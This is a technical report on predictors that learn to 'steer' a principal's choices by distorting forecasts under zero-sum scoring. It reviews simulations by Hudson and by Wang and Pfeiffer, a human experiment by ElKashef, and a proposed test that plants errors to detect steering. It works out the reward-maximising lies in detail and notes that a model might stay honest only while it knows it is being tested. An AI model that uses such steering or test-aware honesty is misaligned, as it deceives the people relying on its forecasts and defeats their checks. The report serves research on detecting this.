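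| The same, over a fixed list | A list of acceptable actions made without the predictors | Honest reports about every action on the list | The predictors' help in drawing up the list |
| One recommends, one predicts | A judgement of how good the outcome was; a commitment to follow the recommendation | An honest recommendation and an honest forecast for it | Combining what the two know; any veto |
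| Shares in the outcome | A judgement of how good the outcome was | An honest recommendation and its expected utility | The rest of the outcome distribution |
| Equal profit shares for several experts | A measure of profit | A limit on the worst-case loss, in the best equilibrium | Up to $n/(n+1)$ of the gain from research; any reward for accuracy |
| Decision auction | A judgement of how good the outcome was | The most confident bidder decides and bears the result | Protection from overconfident bidders |
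| Deducting a known stake | The stake in each decision, here the accuracy gap | Honest reports if the stake is exact; a bounded incentive to lie if it is nearly so | Exact honesty when the stake is unknown |
| Asking for belief and stake | Events that can be checked whichever action is taken | Honest reports of both | Some decisions the principal would otherwise make; sometimes extra payments |
| Utility plus a small accuracy score | A known minimum difference in value between actions | The best action by the predictor's beliefs, and an honest forecast for it | A strong reward for accuracy |
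| Scoring over repeated trials | At least two independent trials of the chosen action; a predictor that knows the true chances | An honest forecast for the chosen action; no gain from steering | Any penalty for steering; use in one-off decisions |

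## Testing a pair for steering

Each of these schemes has drawbacks, so a principal may prefer to keep plain zero-sum scoring and check whether a particular pair of predictors steers. Simulations show that training can teach a predictor to steer and can also remove the behaviour. But under zero-sum scoring, a predictor gains from steering because it has a lasting advantage over its rival on a particular action, and the simulations described here gave neither predictor such an advantage.

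### Hudson's simulated principal

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights determined the true probability of each outcome. The principal had a randomly generated utility function, believed the more favourable report on each action, and chose by softmax, taking action $a$ with probability

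$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{v_a}}{\sum_b e^{v_b}},$$

where $v_a$ is the expected utility of $a$ according to the reports. Better-looking actions are more likely, but every action has some chance.

Hudson trained the predictors on the log score and let the gradient flow through the principal's choice, so each adjustment to a report depended partly on how it would change the action taken. Ordinary training wouldn't include this effect. Including it makes steering easy to learn, so this is a demanding test for a scheme meant to remove the motive to steer.

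The first experiment compared three kinds of training. In one, a lone predictor received its own accuracy score. In another, the predictor competed against an exact copy of itself whose report stayed fixed during each update. In the third, two versions of one network competed. Hudson made the versions differ by using dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units each time it runs. According to Hudson's project report on Manifund, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, this avoided the need to train additional models. All three kinds of training used dropout, so dropout alone couldn't explain a difference between them.

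Hudson measured accuracy in two ways, once weighting each action by the principal's chance of taking it and once weighting all actions equally. The lone predictor improved the most on the first measure. On the second, it improved initially and then got much worse, at which point the principal's utility stopped rising. With either kind of competition, both measures of accuracy improved and utility kept rising. A principal that checked only the forecasts for the actions it took would have judged the worst of the three predictors to be the best.

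The lone predictor's errors were self-reinforcing. The less accurate its forecast for an action, the more it gained by keeping the principal away from that action. Training also discouraged it from correcting the forecast if the correction would make the principal more likely to take the action.

Hudson reports no major change after switching to the Brier score, sampling more than two predictors, or training the model on historical data first. The result also held when the principal took only actions with above-median expected utility, which left some false reports unscored.

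### Why did dropout help a model unlearn steering?

The second experiment started with a predictor that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the two kinds of competition with ordinary training, in which the gradient no longer ran through the principal's choice. Competition with an exact copy did about as well as ordinary training. The dropout pair unlearned steering faster, ended up more accurate and gave the principal higher utility.

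In the preprint, Hudson speculated that this was because the principal took a wider range of actions during training. The published paper suggests instead that slight differences between the reports get the gradient unstuck, because the more accurate predictor gains if the principal takes the action for which its report is more accurate.

The payment formula suggests that both could be right. If a predictor reports $p$ and its rival reports $p^*$, the gradient of its expected payment is

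$$\sum_a (\nabla \pi_a)\big[s(p_a,q_a)-s(p^*_a,q_a)\big] + \sum_a \pi_a \nabla s(p_a,q_a).$$

The first sum rewards changing the principal's choice, and the second rewards accuracy on the actions the principal is likely to take, as ordinary training does. Against an exact copy, the two scores are equal, so the first sum is zero and that method behaves like ordinary training.

With dropout, the scores differ slightly. Suppose action B succeeds half the time, and the two versions report its chance of success as 0.2 and 0.3. The optimistic principal uses 0.3, which is also the more accurate report, so the version that reported it gains if the principal becomes more likely to choose B. The first sum therefore raises that report. If the reports are 0.7 and 0.8, the principal uses 0.8, the less accurate one, and the first sum lowers it. Both changes move the forecast towards 0.5. If a predictor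 has learned to understate the chances of certain actions, the more accurate version's incentive to raise its reports also leads the principal to take a wider range of actions.

Ordinary training with a principal that chooses more evenly among the actions could separate the explanations. If the predictor then unlearned steering as fast as the dropout pair did, the wider range of actions would be enough to explain the result. There may also be less to explain, because the dropout pair's advantage was statistically significant over ordinary training but not over the exact copy.

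### What dropout leaves untested

Hudson treats the dropout pair as evidence about predictors with different information, and concludes that such differences didn't lead to dishonesty when both predictors were in the same model. This result is reassuring about random differences, but it provides little evidence about a predictor that is reliably better on one action.

Dropout creates new differences between the two versions each time the network runs. A version that is ahead on B in one round is equally likely to be ahead or behind in the next, so neither has a reliable advantage there. The two versions also share their weights. As the network learns the truth about B, both reports approach it and the first sum in the gradient shrinks.

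Against a rival with a fixed error, that sum doesn't shrink. In the running example, A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, but the weaker predictor always reports 0.1 for B. If the stronger predictor moves from the truth to slightly overstating B's probability, it loses almost nothing, because the Brier penalty is the square of the exaggeration, while B's chance of being chosen rises in proportion to the exaggeration. The stronger predictor therefore always gains from some exaggeration.

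The size of the effect depends on how strongly the principal favours actions with higher reported values. Suppose every extra 0.1 in reported value multiplies an action's odds by about 2.7. If both predictors report their beliefs, the principal takes B 27% of the time. The definitions imply that the stronger predictor does best by reporting about 0.69 for B, which raises the chance that the principal takes B to 70%. The predictor's expected payment rises from 0.043 to 0.088, and the principal's chance of success falls from 57% to 53%.

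So a predictor with a lasting advantage could steer a principal like Hudson's, even though the principal gives every action some chance of being chosen. Random choice protects the principal only if the principal also divides the scores by the actions' probabilities. A tester could check this with one change to Hudson's simulated world, training two separate networks and either hiding one of the eight variables from one network or shifting that network's reports on one action by a fixed amount.

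### Agents that learned to steer, and agents that didn't

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, studied agents that had different evidence. Their principal chooses between two urns and wants a red one. Two-thirds of the balls in a red urn are red, compared with one-third in a blue urn. The principal starts with a public estimate for each urn. Each agent in turn draws a ball, sees its colour and revises the estimates. The agent is paid the improvement in log score over the previous estimate.

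In one set of simulations, the principal chose the better-looking urn 90% of the time and the other 10%, and divided the scores by those probabilities. The agents learned to report accurately. With 3, 5, 9 or 15 agents that had each seen one ball, the final estimates were about as good as those of a single agent that had seen all the balls.

Wang and Pfeiffer then had the principal always take the better-looking urn. A lone agent usually still learned to be honest, but from some starting points it learned to steer. After drawing a red ball from one urn, it understated the other urn's chance of being red.

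Steering can earn the agent more than honesty. Suppose the public estimates are 50% for urn 1 and 70% for urn 2, and the agent draws a red ball from urn 1, which raises its estimate for that urn to 67%. If it reports honestly, the principal takes urn 2, and the agent earns nothing because it has no new information about that urn. If it instead reports 66% for urn 2, the principal takes urn 1 and the agent expects to earn 0.057.

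The agent would also earn 0.057 by getting urn 1 chosen after drawing a blue ball from it. But urn 1's chance would then be only 33%, so the agent would have to report even less than that for urn 2. If it lowered its report only to 50%, the principal would still choose urn 2 and the agent would lose 0.082. The first small steps towards the lie therefore worsen the score, so gradient training tends not to find it. Wang and Pfeiffer saw agents learn to steer only after red balls, and they give the same explanation.

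This makes honesty after training hard to interpret. A predictor may stay honest because it gains nothing by steering, or because training never found a lie that would benefit it. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that later studies use methods that search the whole range of strategies, though these take far more computation.

*With three agents, the first one learned to overstate both urns.* The later agents corrected the overstatement, so the final estimates were about as accurate as under the random rule, but the first agent received a much larger share of the payments. The new mechanic forecasts above his own belief for a similar reason. The principal takes an urn only if the later evidence favors it, so by overstating early, the first agent collects some of the reward for evidence that others bring.

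The first agent's reports were false, but they did the principal little harm. A test for steering therefore has to check which actions the principal takes, as well as whether the reports are honest.

Wang and Pfeiffer's agents differ from an unequal pair in that each competed against the previous estimate, and none had better evidence than the others on average. The agents also followed a simple rule. Each ball shifted an agent's report by a fixed amount on a logarithmic scale, so an agent couldn't tell a bigger lie when the choice was less close.

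### Experiments with human traders

ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, ran a similar urn experiment with people. Participants received private signals and traded first in a prediction market about one urn, then in a decision market about two urns. The decision markets combined the private signals, but how well they did so depended on whether the decision rule gave traders a reason to be honest. The rule also affected how people traded.

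Few such experiments existed when ElKashef began. A 2016 thesis by Forsell compared the accuracy of decision markets and prediction markets, and a 2017 study by Teschner and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to examine how manipulation affects the quality of decisions. ElKashef thought earlier experiments with people had mostly revealed possible problems with combining information and hadn't shown convincingly that decision markets work.

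ElKashef's results support the theory's claim that decision rules matter. But the participants received different signals, so the experiment is closer to a test of private information than to a test of differences in capability.

### Planting an error

A tester can give one predictor a lasting advantage by planting a known error in the other. The procedure below follows from the report's earlier examples and isn't an established test.

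The tester needs questions with known true probabilities, such as draws from simulated urns. Before training anything, the tester can have a program try every combination of reports against the planted error. With two actions and reports in steps of one percentage point, there are about 10,000 combinations. This search shows whether steering earns more than honest reporting and which lie earns the most. If steering earns more but the trained predictor stays honest, training may have failed to find the lie. The tester should then repeat the training from several starting points, including some where the predictor already steers. If the payments reward steering, a predictor that starts out steering should continue.

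The easiest way to plant an error is to shift the weaker predictor's reports on action B by a fixed amount. This is enough to test how the stronger predictor behaves. But the weaker model's own beliefs about B are still correct, so testing its response requires changing them, for example by training it on falsified records of B. Putting a false document in its prompt is easier than training, but the model may treat the document as unreliable and hedge.

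The stronger predictor also needs a way to learn about the error, either by competing against its rival for many rounds or by seeing the rival's past scores on each topic. Otherwise it can't exploit the error, and the tester learns very little from its honesty.

The tester then asks the same questions under two conditions. In the live condition, the principal uses the reports to choose an action. In the baseline condition, a random draw picks the action, and the predictors know that their reports can't affect it. Afterwards, the tester applies the principal's decision rule to the baseline reports to see which action the principal would have chosen. The tester should also run both conditions without the planted error, because a model might answer differently whenever its answers matter, for reasons unrelated to its rival.

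Let $L$ be the share of live decisions in which the principal takes B, and $H$ the share in which it would have taken B on the baseline reports. With a subscript of 1 for the planted error and 0 for no error, the estimated effect of steering is

$$(L_1 - H_1) - (L_0 - H_0).$$

Suppose that without the error, B's share is 48% in the baseline and 50% live, and that with the error, it is 45% in the baseline and 71% live. The share rises by 2 percentage points without the error and by 26 with it, so the effect is $26 - 2 = 24$ percentage points.

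Testing a pair for steering doesn't always take many decisions. If B's share is 5% in the baseline and 15% live, the difference reaches two standard errors with about 70 decisions in each condition. A rise from 5% to 7% would take about 1,100 in each. The full comparison across all four sets of decisions needs more.

### How steering differs from ordinary error

Planting an underestimate of B in the weaker predictor gives a clearer test for steering than planting an overestimate, except under the disagreement-seeking rule. If the weaker predictor overrates B, an optimistic principal may take B more often even though both predictors report their beliefs. This is ordinary forecasting error, and it appears equally in the baseline and live conditions. Under the other rules, if the weaker predictor underrates B, honest reports make the principal take B less often or leave its choices unchanged,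 depending on the decision rule, while steering makes it take B more often.

The table shows what the definitions predict for the running example, in which the weaker predictor underrates only B. The shares are for an error of 0.4. The softmax row uses the odds from the earlier calculation and the more favourable report on each action.

| Decision rule | Error needed for steering to pay | B's share, honest | B's share, steering | Sign in the stronger predictor's reports |
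|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic-max | More than 0.1 | 0% | 100% | B just above 0.6 |
| Softmax | Any | 27% | 70% | B near 0.69 |
| Mean-max | Any | 0% | 100% | A far below 0.6 |
| Random-max | More than about 0.07 | 0% | 50% | A and B both near 0.55 |
| Disagreement-seeking | None: honesty is enough | 100% | 100% | None |

The tester can check for these thresholds by varying the error. Under optimistic-max, B's share should stay near zero until the error reaches 0.1 and then rise sharply. Under mean-max, the gain from a tiny error is so small that steering may not appear until the error is much larger.

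The disagreement-seeking rule needs a different test, because the principal takes B here even if both predictors are honest. The tester can plant a small error about A and a larger one about B in the weaker predictor. The stronger predictor will disagree with its rival about both actions if it is honest, but if it is steering, it will copy the rival's mistake about A so that they differ only about B.

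Changing A's value gives another check for steering under optimistic-max. Suppose the tester lowers A's true chance from 0.6 to 0.55, tells both predictors, and leaves B unchanged. A steering predictor will lower its claim about B from about 0.61 to about 0.56, because that is now enough to get B chosen. A predictor that is just wrong about B has no reason to change its forecast.

The tester should also swap the roles by planting the same error in the other predictor. If B's share rises both times, each predictor steers when it has the advantage. If it rises only once, one predictor may not have learned to steer, or its reports on B may have another cause. Moving the error to a third action, C, helps distinguish these explanations. A predictor that steers should shift towards C, while one that just favours B will keep favouring it. If the tester plants the same error in both predictors, neither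 has an expected advantage on B, so B's share should return to its baseline.

Predictors with private information may change their reports between conditions without changing the principal's choices, as Wang and Pfeiffer's first agent mostly did. This is acceptable if the tester needs only good decisions, but not if they want to use the forecasts themselves.

The comparison also relies on the predictors believing that their baseline reports have no influence. A model that thinks someone will act on those reports may steer in both conditions, and comparing the two would then miss the steering. Checking the baseline reports against the true probabilities can reveal it. A model that recognises the planted error as a test and is honest only during the test is harder to catch.
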